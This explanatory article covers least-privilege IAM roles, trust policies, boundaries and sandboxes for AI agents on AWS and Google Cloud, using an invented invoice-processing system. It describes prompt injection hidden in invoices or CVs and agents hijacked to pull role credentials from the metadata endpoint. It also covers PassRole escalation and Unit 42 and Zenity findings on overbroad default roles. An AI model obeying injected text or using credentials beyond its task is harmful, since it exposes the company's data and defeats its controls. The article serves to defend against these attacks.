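# Least-privilege permissions and credential rotation for AI agents in the cloud

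## How software is given permission to act in a cloud

Identity and access management (IAM) is the system a cloud platform uses to decide who may do what to which resource. It covers programs as well as people who sign in with a password. When a program needs to read a file, add a row to a database or start another program, it sends a request to the platform, which checks the request against the permissions of the program's identity. IAM also covers AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call in pursuit of a goal. An agent that runs in a cloud has an identity there, permissions attached to that identity, and often a few keys for services elsewhere.

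Two long-standing practices limit the harm when a program goes wrong or someone steals its credentials. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job needs. Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one. Both are easier to apply to software that does the same thing every day than to agents.

As an example, an invented company uses four agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. An orchestrator receives each new invoice and assigns the work to the other three. A document reader extracts the supplier, the amount and the due date, a ledger writer enters them in the accounts, and a mail sender sends the supplier a confirmation. The company runs all four on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have equivalents for most of the AWS features involved, under other names.

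### One request from the document reader

Suppose an invoice arrives and the orchestrator starts the document reader. The reader runs in AgentCore Runtime, an AWS service for hosting agents. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each user session gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine that the service destroys when the session ends.

At this point the reader has code but no permissions. Those come from a role, an identity that holds permissions but has no password or permanent key. A person or program with the right to use a role "assumes" it for a limited time. An execution role is the role that a function or a managed agent runtime assumes while it runs. Every role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it, and the trust policy of the reader's role lists the AgentCore service. Lambda, AWS's service for running functions on demand, works the same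 way. AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role* explains that Lambda automatically assumes a function's execution role when someone invokes the function, provided that the role's trust policy lists Lambda.

Assuming the role produces temporary credentials, which consist of an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. They last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS rejects them, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. The agent's code gets them from the metadata endpoint, a local address inside the microVM that returns the role's current credentials. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the microVM can call this address. The endpoint returns the same credentials to the agent's own code and to a script that someone tricked the agent into running.

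Some platforms don't use a metadata endpoint. An ordinary Lambda function reads its credentials from environment variables, which are named values that the platform sets. Functions that use SnapStart, a feature that starts them from a saved snapshot, use an access token to fetch credentials from a local address instead, because credentials saved in the snapshot could expire before the function resumes (AWS's *Activating and managing Lambda SnapStart* describes both methods). An attacker who can run code inside the function can get the credentials either way.

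To fetch the invoice, the reader's code builds a request for the file `incoming/1047.pdf` and computes a signature from the request and the secret access key. With temporary credentials, the request must also include the session token. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the signatures differ. The request never includes the secret key. But anyone who copies all three strings out of the microVM can sign requests from another computer until the credentials expire, unless a policy restricts where requests may come from.

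After a valid signature establishes who is making a request, IAM decides whether to allow it. AWS's *How IAM works* describes the information IAM uses. The principal is the identity making the request, here the reader's role. Any identity that the cloud can grant permissions to, human or software, can be a principal. The action is the requested operation, here fetching a file, and the resource is the thing it acts on, here one invoice. IAM also considers circumstances such as the time and the sender's IP address. It checks all of this against the policies that apply, which are documents that allow or deny actions on resources. IAM refuses any request that no policy allows, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. The reader's role has a policy that allows this request, so the storage service returns the invoice.

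Programs in containers get permissions in a similar way, with an extra step. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, groups them into pods and gives each pod a service account, which Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* defines as a non-human account that provides a distinct identity in a cluster. On Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, AWS recommends associating that service account with an IAM role, which gives the pod access to AWS credentials much like the reader's.

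### A policy statement, line by line

The reader's role needs a policy with one statement in it:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/incoming/*"
}
```

The first line makes this a permission; the alternative is `Deny`. In the second line, `s3` is Amazon's file storage service and `GetObject` is the operation that fetches one file's contents. The third line identifies the files by their Amazon Resource Name, the format AWS uses to name everything a customer owns. `example-invoices` is the storage bucket, `incoming/` is the folder, and the star matches any file in it.

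The statement does not let the reader change or delete an invoice. It does not let the reader list the folder either, because listing is a separate action, so the reader can fetch only files whose names it already has. The statement is adapted from AWS's own example for AgentCore, which also allows writing and covers a whole bucket. This version is narrower because the reader never writes files and needs only one folder.

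The invoice reader would also have worked with a statement that had `s3:*` as the action and `*` as the resource, and no test of its normal work would have failed. This is how excess permissions get into production. AWS notes that developers sometimes grant a function more permissions than it requires while they are building it, and advises them to cut the policy back before release.

### Least privilege

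The principle of least privilege is about as old as shared computers. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Most people cite the version in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the 1975 page for a university course in computer security.

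Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, rather than from attackers. For example, a program without permission to delete files cannot delete them by mistake. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces the ways those programs can interact badly and the number to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with a second principle, fail-safe defaults, which means starting from no access and listing what to permit, rather than starting from full access and listing what to forbid. They argued that people quickly notice a missing permission because the program stops working, while a missing prohibition breaks nothing and can go unnoticed for years. IAM follows the principle by refusing every request that no policy allows, but this doesn't help when a developer grants too much access by writing a star (*) in a policy.

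### The confused deputy

A program can have exactly the permissions it needs and still use them for the wrong person. This is called the confused deputy problem, after a "nearly true story" that Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. The story is about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that any customer could run, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory, which held the statistics file. The billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory,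 and the output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had permission to access that file, but the customer did not. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, with no way to keep them apart.

If the company had let the compiler write only to the statistics file in that directory, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it as the destination for the debugging output, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Least privilege reduces what a confused deputy can damage, but it doesn't protect whatever the deputy needs access to for its job.

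Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the right to use a particular object. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and the compiler uses that ticket to write to the file. A customer without a ticket for the billing file therefore cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

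Clouds have the same problem. The AgentCore service assumes roles on behalf of many customers, so if a trust policy names only the service, another customer's resource could get the service to assume the company's role. AWS recommends adding conditions that limit the role's use to the company's own account and, where possible, to one named resource. It also advises giving an agent's execution role no more privileges than the people and programs that can invoke the agent. Otherwise, someone with few permissions could use the agent to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves.

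### What an agent changes

If the document reader were an ordinary program, it would fetch a file, search it for an amount and pass the amount on, in that order every time. If its role also allowed deleting files, the program would probably not use that permission unless a programmer made a mistake or an attacker found a bug.

Developers largely fix the steps of traditional software in advance, whereas an agent can choose its steps as it runs, depending on the task and on what it reads. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes a trade-off between this flexibility and security. Nobody can list the calls an agent will make by reading its code. If an agent has an unneeded permission to delete files, the model might use it, perhaps to tidy up by deleting a duplicate invoice.

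It may also do so because of prompt injection, which is text planted in an agent's input that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. A supplier, or anyone posing as one, could hide instructions in an invoice by using white text on a white background.

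The post's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and invoice text as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark outside text as data, scan for known attacks, or train models to give the developers' instructions priority. David C, who calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy", expects such measures to make injection harder but doubts that anything will ever rule it out. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, could in principle have been fixed with a better way to keep its two authorities apart.

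The post recommends designing the system as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and using ordinary code and permissions that do not depend on the model to limit what those tools can do. That assumption is too weak for an agent that can run code, because such an agent can call the metadata endpoint. Whoever steers it then has every permission of the role, including those that none of its tools were built to use.

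Ordinary programs get hijacked too, and an attacker who can run code on a web server also gets the server's whole role. But taking over a server requires a flaw in its software, while an attacker can reach the document reader by sending an invoice, which the company has invited strangers to do.

Kim and colleagues list a related attack in which the attacker supplies false data, such as a wrong value for a sensitive financial parameter, instead of instructions. Permissions offer limited protection here too. If an invoice carries a forged bank account number, the reader reads it and the writer records it, and both act within permissions they need for their work.

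### What each of the four agents needs

Written out as permissions, the invoice system's needs are short.

| Agent | Its job | Permission it needs | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Start the other three agents | Invoke three named agents | Temporary |
| Document reader | Extract details from invoices | Read files in one storage folder | Temporary |
| Ledger writer | Record invoices | Add rows to one table | Temporary |
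| Mail sender | Write to suppliers | Read one stored API key | Temporary, plus the API key |

Unlike the others, the mail sender uses an outside mail service that doesn't recognize AWS roles. That service accepts an API key, a long string that works like a password. The key is a static secret, meaning that it stays valid until someone changes or revokes it. AWS's *Working with Lambda environment variables* recommends storing such keys in AWS Secrets Manager and not in a function's environment variables, and the company is assumed to do so in the table. IAM then controls who can fetch the key but not how it is used afterwards. Once the mail sender has fetched the key, a copy of it works from any computer, for as long as the mail service accepts it and for whatever the mail service lets it do.

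With four roles instead of one, an instruction injected into an invoice cannot make the document reader send mail or alter the accounts directly. It can still reach the other agents through the reader's summary, which goes to the orchestrator. The orchestrator passes parts of the summary to the ledger writer and the mail sender, and another language model reads the text at each step.

David C cites a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading one supplier's invoice would then have no access to another supplier's. The policy statement for the document reader does not meet that standard because its star covers every invoice in the folder. An agent given `1047.pdf` could easily guess the name `1046.pdf` and read that file too.

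## Writing the execution role for an agent

The statement that lets the document reader fetch invoices is only one part of its execution role. The company also has to decide who may assume the role, which other calls the agent must make to run, and which limits should hold even if a developer later makes a mistake.

### One role per agent

Each of the four agents gets its own role, so a hijacked document reader can't reach the ledger or the mail key. Separate roles also make it clear in the logs which agent made each call, which makes an incident easier to investigate. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, agents share keys and some use the same roles as people. Each agent has a dedicated role starting at the second level.

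AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* also advises against letting several AWS services share a role. If the company later moves part of the reader's work to a Lambda function, that function should have its own role.

### The trust policy

The trust policy of the reader's role looks like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
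    "Principal": { "Service": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com" },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "444455556666" },
      "ArnLike": {
        "aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:444455556666:runtime/documentReader-*"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

Only the AgentCore service may assume the role, and only on behalf of a resource that meets both conditions. The `aws:SourceAccount` condition keeps out other AWS customers, who could otherwise use the service as a confused deputy. The `aws:SourceArn` condition restricts which resource within the company's account may use the role.

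The template in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* has the same two conditions, but its source ARN ends in a star after the account number. Any AgentCore resource in that account and region could then use the role, including the mail sender if someone configured it to. The version above accepts only runtimes whose names start with `documentReader-`. The star after that prefix stands for an identifier that AgentCore adds when the company creates the runtime. The company can then replace the star with the actual identifier. AWS calls a full ARN the most effective protection against the confused deputy problem.

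### Named actions on named resources

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* advises starting with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. Besides fetching invoices, the reader has to call a language model and record what it does. This is its full policy, adapted from AWS's template:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadIncomingInvoices",
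      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/incoming/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "CallOneModel",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID"
    },
    {
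      "Sid": "WriteOwnLogs",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "logs:CreateLogGroup",
        "logs:CreateLogStream",
        "logs:DescribeLogStreams",
        "logs:PutLogEvents"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:444455556666:log-group:/aws/bedrock-agentcore/runtimes/documentReader-*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "FindLogGroups",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:DescribeLogGroups",
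      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:444455556666:log-group:*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "SendMetrics",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "cloudwatch:PutMetricData",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "cloudwatch:namespace": "bedrock-agentcore" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The template is broader in several places. It allows calls to every foundation model in every region, and it lets an agent write to the logs of any other AgentCore agent in the account, so a hijacked reader could add false entries to the mail sender's log. The version for agents in container images also lets them download images from every repository in the account's region. The company uploads the reader's code as a zip file and doesn't trace its requests, so the reader's role leaves out the image and tracing permissions. It also leaves out the right to change the log group's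 access policy. A test deployment should show whether the reader needs any of the omitted permissions.

The last statement must use `*` as its resource because IAM cannot restrict sending metrics to a particular resource. The condition instead limits the role to sending metrics in one namespace.

A developer in a hurry might write this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
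    "Action": ["s3:*", "bedrock:*", "logs:*", "cloudwatch:*"],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

It covers the same four services, and the reader would work normally with it. Suppose the company's account contains six storage buckets. A hijacked reader could then do the following:

| | Narrow policy | Wildcard policy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions allowed | 8 | Several hundred |
| Read files | One folder in one bucket | All six buckets |
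| Change or delete files | None | All six buckets |
| Change who can access a bucket | None | All six buckets |
| Call language models | One | Every model available to the account |
| Use logs | List log names, add to its own log | Read, add to or delete any log |
| Turn off the logging of model calls | No | Yes |

`s3:*` includes the right to change who can access a bucket, which is easy to overlook. A hijacked agent could use that right to give an outside account access that lasts after the agent's own credentials expire. Tools as well as developers can create policies this broad. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an AWS toolkit created agent roles with privileges across the whole account.

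With the narrow policy, a hijacked reader can still read every invoice in the folder, run up a bill for model calls and put misleading entries in its own log. IAM also doesn't control ordinary internet traffic, so the rules of the network the reader runs in determine whether it can send an invoice to an outside website.

### Conditions on place, time and tags

The condition in the first statement lets the reader fetch invoices only through the company's own virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network within AWS. Someone who copies the reader's credentials to a computer outside the VPC can't use them to fetch invoices. The company has to connect the reader to the VPC and set up a private endpoint there for the storage service, or the reader's legitimate requests will fail too.

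The condition does not stop a hijacked reader still running in its usual place, because its requests come from the right network. The other conditions that AWS recommends have the same weakness. `aws:RequestedRegion` restricts an agent to approved regions, and `aws:CurrentTime` restricts it to certain hours, which might suit an agent that only runs at night. `aws:ResourceTag` restricts it to resources with a particular tag, so anyone who can change the tags can also change what the agent can reach.

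Conditions can also separate an agent's actions from a person's when both use the same role, as often happens with coding assistants. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting them to outside services. The MCP servers that AWS operates mark every request they pass on, and a policy can, for example, deny deletions that carry the mark. But AWS warns that an assistant that can also run shell commands can delete the same file with AWS's command-line program, and that request carries no mark. A role without permission to delete files blocks both requests.

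### Permission boundaries and organization-wide denies

A permission boundary limits what a role can do, whatever its other policies grant, but grants nothing itself. In the invoice system, the company could write one boundary for all four agents, allowing only the actions and resources that at least one of them needs, and no IAM actions. If a developer attached an administrator policy to the reader's role to get rid of an error, the reader could write to the ledger and fetch the API key, but it couldn't open the company's other buckets or create new roles.

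A separate boundary for each agent would be tighter, but it would largely repeat the role's own policy, and the company would have to update both whenever an agent's job changed. Either way, developers should not control the boundary, and AWS suggests that a security team attach it.

Larger companies usually have many AWS accounts, which they can group with a service called AWS Organizations. A service control policy limits what the principals in those accounts can do, while a resource control policy limits what anyone can do to the accounts' resources, including callers from outside. These policies suit rules with no exceptions. AWS suggests tagging every role meant for agents, for example with the key `Usage` and the value `Agent`. A service control policy could then contain this statement:

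```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["iam:*", "organizations:*"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/Usage": "Agent" }
  }
}
```

The rule stops every tagged agent role from changing permissions, including roles that other teams create later. It doesn't cover roles that someone forgot to tag, so the company needs to check for those.

### How the policies combine

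One more policy can apply to a request. A session policy is an extra restriction that a program attaches to one set of temporary credentials when it asks for them, for example to limit the reader to a single invoice. When the resource has no policy of its own, the rule for combining everything is:

> effective permissions = (role policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organization policies) − explicit denies

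The symbol ∩ means intersection, so all four policies must allow a request. If the boundary, session policy or organization policy is missing, its term drops out of the formula, but a role without a role policy has no permissions.

Suppose the reader is working on invoice 1047 with a session policy for that file alone:

| Request | Role policy | Boundary | Session policy | Organization | Result |
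|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch `1047.pdf` | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Fetch `1046.pdf` | Allows | Allows | Silent | Allows | Refused |
| Add a row to the ledger | Silent | Allows | Silent | Allows | Refused |
| Create a role | Silent | Silent | Silent | Denies | Refused |

A policy that doesn't mention a request has the same effect here as one that denies it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* calls a denial written in the policy an explicit deny, and the difference matters when the resource has its own policy.

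### Exceptions when the resource has its own policy

A storage bucket can have its own policy, called a resource-based policy, that grants or restricts access to it. Within one AWS account, access to most resources requires permission from either the resource's policy or the role's policy, not both. If a payroll bucket's policy grants the reader's role access, the reader can open payroll files even though its own policy doesn't list them.

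Whether the boundary and the session policy still apply depends on how the bucket policy identifies the reader, as AWS (2025) explains:

| The bucket policy grants access to | Do the boundary and session policy still limit it? |
|---|---|
| The reader's role | Yes |
| One particular session of that role | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that names the role's ARN | No |

In the second and third cases, an explicit deny and the organization's policies still protect the payroll files, but a boundary that simply doesn't mention them does not. So if the company wants to be sure that no agent ever opens the payroll bucket, it should explicitly deny access rather than rely on leaving the bucket out of every allow list.

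Role trust policies and encryption key policies have to allow access themselves, whatever the caller's role permits. For a request from another account, AWS requires both the caller's policy and the resource's policy to allow access. For a call to an agent in AgentCore, the policies on both the runtime and the endpoint that receives the call have to allow it.

### Four identities in one call

When the reader fetches an invoice, AWS's guidance distinguishes up to four identities, and different limits belong on each.

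| Identity | In the invoice system | Limits that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The reader's entry in AgentCore's directory | None in AWS's scheme; it establishes which agent is acting |
| Service | The reader's execution role | Broad limits, through the role policy and the boundary |
| Transaction | The credentials for one invoice | Limits for one operation, through session policies, session tags and conditions |
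| User | The employee who asked for the work, if there is one | That employee's own access, which the resource checks |

If the role policy named the current invoice, someone would have to rewrite it for every invoice. But if a ban on deleting files existed only in session policies, it would not apply when the agent's code requested credentials without a session policy. AgentCore's runtime settings cannot narrow the execution role for a single call, so the agent's code has to request narrower credentials itself.

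The invoice system usually has no user, because an arriving invoice starts the work. But an employee might ask the orchestrator to look up an old invoice. AWS recommends passing a signed token that identifies the employee, so that the service holding the invoice can check that person's access. It warns against having the agent assume the employee's role, because the agent would then have all of the employee's permissions for the whole session, and the logs would no longer show clearly whether the agent or the employee had acted.

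### Passing a stronger role

A principal can gain power without any change to its own role. Whoever creates a Lambda function must specify the role it will use, which AWS calls passing a role. Lambda checks that the creator has permission to create functions and has the `iam:PassRole` permission for that role. In AWS's example, Alice isn't allowed to use the storage service. If she can pass another service a role that has storage access, that service can read or change files on her behalf.

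Suppose a developer lets the orchestrator create Lambda functions and pass any role so that it can create temporary helpers. A hijacked orchestrator could use these two harmless-looking actions to write its own function, give it an administrator's role and have it do whatever the attacker wants. This works only if the administrator's role is in the same account and its trust policy lists Lambda, but neither is unusual.

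None of the four agents should have `iam:PassRole`. The people and programs that deploy them need it, and AWS advises listing the roles they may pass instead of using `*` alone. The condition `iam:PassedToService` can limit which services receive a role. `iam:PassRole` doesn't support conditions on a role's tags, so many policies select roles by name, and a role's name can then determine who may pass it. For example, the full-access policy that AWS publishes for AgentCore lets anyone who holds it pass that service any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in the name.

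Passing a role also creates no separate entry in CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services. To see which role a function received, an investigator has to look up the event that created the function.

Letting a principal pass only roles with certain names is not enough if it can also create roles with those names. AWS's *Deployment roles* contains the deployment policies for ABCA, a sample project that runs agents in the background. The policies let the deployment role pass only roles whose names begin with the project's prefix, and only to nine listed services, but they also let it create roles with that prefix and write their policies. Whoever controls the deployment role could create a role with the right name, give it full access and pass it to a function. A permissions boundary on the deployment role wouldn't fix this by itself, because it wouldn't limit the roles that the deployment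 role creates. AWS advises letting developers create roles only if every new role has a permissions boundary and sits in a designated path, and letting them pass only roles from that path. The same advice applies to the deployment role.

### When the agent is stronger than its callers

Anyone who can invoke an agent can also use its permissions indirectly. AWS advises giving an agent's role no more permissions than its callers have, but this is awkward to follow in the invoice system. The orchestrator can't read invoices or write to the ledger, but it invokes agents that can. To follow the advice literally, the company would have to give the orchestrator the permissions of the other three agents, and an attacker who hijacked it could then use them directly.

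A more workable approach is to treat permission to invoke an agent as permission to do everything a caller might get that agent to do. The orchestrator is then the most powerful of the four, even though it has few permissions of its own, so the company should strictly limit who can invoke it. The suppliers have no permissions in the account, but the text of their invoices influences what the reader does. The reader's role should therefore allow only actions the company could tolerate from a hostile supplier.

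AgentCore has a separate permission for running commands directly inside an agent's microVM. A person with this permission can fetch the execution role's credentials from the metadata endpoint and bypass the agent's instructions and tools. AWS recommends giving it to fewer people than can invoke the agent.

### Tools that run code

Some agents write and run their own programs. For example, the document reader might write a short script to add up the columns of an invoice spreadsheet. If that script runs in the reader's own microVM, it can use the reader's credentials, and so can an attacker who influenced the script through the invoice.

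The usual answer is to run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment separate from the agent. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* treats the place where the agent itself runs as trusted and the sandbox as the place for unsafe work, and it gives a script for a complex calculation as an example of what belongs in the sandbox. How much the code can reach from there depends on the platform:

- AgentCore's sandbox, Code Interpreter, can have its own role, which the company chooses when creating it, according to AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter*. If the company reuses the reader's role there, the sandbox protects none of the reader's permissions.
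- The Serverless Framework, a deployment tool, creates a separate role for each custom Code Interpreter, and by default that role can only write logs. According to Serverless' *AgentCore Code Interpreter for agents*, an agent's generated role already allows it to use the interpreter that AWS manages, while a developer has to add permission for a custom one.
- Lambda MicroVMs, which AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* introduced for code written by users or AI, can run with no role at all. AWS's *Security and permissions* notes that such a MicroVM can't access other AWS services. It can't send its logs to AWS's logging service either.
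- Google's sandbox has no network access and a limited file system, according to Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, and Google's *Introducing Code Execution* adds that code inside it can't reach the metadata service.

A sandbox with no role is enough for the spreadsheet. The reader fetches the file with its own permissions, passes it to the sandbox and gets the total back, so the script never needs access to the bucket.

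A sandbox without credentials can still leak the data the agent puts into it. If Code Interpreter's network setting allows internet access, a malicious script could send the invoice elsewhere. Google's sandboxes can keep their contents for up to 14 days. If the reader used the same sandbox for several suppliers, a script from one supplier's invoice could read data left over from another's, so each invoice should get a new sandbox.

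### Agents whose needs are hard to list

The document reader does nearly the same thing every day. It is harder to write a role for an assistant that answers any question employees have about the company's finances, because nobody knows in advance what data it will need. If the role is too narrow, the assistant will fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and developers may decide that broad access is the only practical choice.

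Listing every permission a program needs is difficult even for deployment software, which makes largely predictable calls, unlike an agent. The ABCA deployment policies started from a thorough code review, but logs from a live deployment showed 36 actions that the review had missed. The policies reached their current form after seven rounds of deployment. There are three of them because AWS limits each policy to 6,144 characters.

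AWS accepts part of the objection. Its role manager, generally available since August (AWS, 2026), creates roles automatically when someone sets up a service in the console. *Create roles automatically with role manager* explains that well-defined tasks get only the permissions they need, while open-ended work, such as running the customer's own code, gets broad access. For a Lambda function, AWS attaches the PowerUserAccess policy, which gives broad access to AWS services but excludes the management of IAM, organizations and account settings. AWS recommends narrowing such roles before production, and its tools can suggest a policy based on logs of past use.

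A company can limit an agent without knowing which calls it will make. AWS advises asking how much damage would be acceptable if the agent acted outside its intended use, and setting permissions accordingly. A finance assistant, for example, could have read-only access to all the accounting data and no access to payroll. Employees could then ask it questions that no developer had thought of. If the assistant occasionally has to correct an entry, it can request permission for that one operation, and an automated workflow can withdraw the permission afterwards.

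Some requests will still fail with an access-denied error. AWS warns against adding a permission each time this happens, because the role gradually becomes broad without anyone deciding that it should. A refused request may reveal a permission the agent needs, but it may also be the first sign of a prompt injection, so someone should find out why the agent made it.

A short list of permitted actions would defeat the purpose of an agent that has to change many things, such as one that repairs faults anywhere in a company's cloud systems. Permissions boundaries and organization-wide deny policies can still keep the agent away from IAM and its own logs, and the company can run it in an account that contains only the systems it is supposed to repair.

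### Splitting the work

Dividing a broad job among several agents makes each role shorter and easier to check. If the finance assistant had a separate agent for corrections, text hidden in a document could not make the assistant change the accounts directly. An attacker would have to get a harmful request past the second agent, which could accept only a few kinds of correction and check each one with ordinary code.

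Another option is to keep one agent and give each of its tools different credentials. The agent starts with a minimal execution role and requests temporary credentials for each tool, with a session policy that allows only what that tool needs. This limits what an attacker can do by misusing a tool. It is weaker against an attacker who can run code in the agent's microVM, because that code can use the execution role to request credentials for any tool without the session policy. Separate agents don't have this problem as long as none of their roles can assume another's.

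A shared entry point for tools can undo some of the separation. AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to many tools, uses one execution role per gateway, and that role needs every permission the gateway's AWS tools require. AWS recommends limiting each tool separately and passing on the user's identity so that the service behind the tool can check it. A company could also set up separate gateways for tools that read data and tools that change it.

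Every split adds roles that someone has to write, test and keep up to date. ABCA, a single application, creates 16 or 17 roles for its running parts, nine or ten of them for the functions that handle incoming requests. More agents also mean more model calls, so the work takes longer and costs more. In the invoice system, splitting off the document reader is worthwhile because it takes in text from strangers and needs neither the ledger nor the mail key. Splitting it again, into one agent that reads amounts and another that reads due dates, would gain almost nothing, because both would need the same folder.

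## What the cloud platforms grant agents by default

If a developer doesn't write a role for an agent, the platform or its deployment tool usually supplies a default. Researchers examined the defaults on Amazon's AgentCore and Google's Vertex AI and found that on both platforms, one hijacked agent could reach far more than its own data. AWS has since narrowed its default role for AgentCore, but other broad defaults remain, and AWS introduced a new one in August 2026.

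### The AgentCore starter toolkit

The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line tool that AWS released so that developers could get an agent running quickly. It sets up the agent's runtime, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its container image and an execution role. Unit 42 examined the role and found stars where the policy could have listed one memory store or one repository. If the invoice company had deployed its four agents this way, a hijacked document reader would have had these powers:

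| What the role covered | What a hijacked document reader could do |
|---|---|
| Every agent's memory | Read or alter what the other three agents remember |
| Every code interpreter | Run code with the permissions of an interpreter that another team set up |
| Every container image | Download the code of other agents and of unrelated programs |
| Every other agent | Start the ledger writer or the mail sender without going through the orchestrator |

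Access to memory is dangerous because agents act on what they remember. Someone who altered the ledger writer's memory could add a false note that a supplier had changed its bank account. Access to code interpreters is a less obvious risk. Interpreters run with their own roles, so an agent allowed to use all of them can use the permissions of the most powerful one, even though its own role doesn't list them.

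The memory stores had some protection, because a program has to know a store's identifier to read it. But Unit 42 found such an identifier inside a container image, and the role could download every image in the account. A reviewer who checked the policy one statement at a time could easily miss that the permission to download images could expose the identifiers needed to use the permission to read memory.

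Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS told the researchers that the roles the toolkit creates automatically have "a flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing.

The study assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so it does not address how hard it is to gain that control. In March 2026 AWS disclosed one possible way, a flaw in the toolkit. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), versions before 0.1.13 did not properly verify who owned a storage bucket, so an outsider could have inserted code during the build, which would then have run in the agent's runtime.

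An easier way became public in October, when Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, disclosed a chain of weaknesses it named AgentCorruption. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AgentCorruption* that anyone who could chat with one publicly reachable agent could get its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including source code, private conversations and stored API keys. Cornelißen considers only the first step new, since cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years.

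The first step has been harder since February, and Zenity found that AWS reduced the default role's permissions sometime between June and the end of September. If Unit 42 examined the same role, those permissions stayed broad for more than six months after the first report. AWS does not consider AgentCorruption a vulnerability.

### Google's shared service agent

Vertex AI Agent Engine, now called Agent Runtime, is Google's service for hosting agents. By default, these agents run as a service agent, a service account that Google manages so that one of its services can work in a customer's project. In *Double Agents*, Unit 42 deployed its own agent with a tool that revealed the credentials it ran with. Those credentials could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. With these defaults, the document reader could have opened the payroll files without anyone deciding to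 give it access.

Unit 42 built the malicious agent itself, so the study shows what any code inside such an agent could do, not whether an outsider could take over a well-made one. The researchers were particularly concerned about ready-made agents that developers download and deploy, since these could contain a similar hidden tool.

The same credentials gave access to some of Google's own systems. The researchers downloaded restricted container images that form the core of the service and read deployment files in the Google-managed project where the agent ran. They also found a reference to a restricted internal bucket but did not have permission to access it. Google told them that separate controls prevent the service agent from changing Google's production images, so a hijacked agent could not use this access to insert code into other customers' agents.

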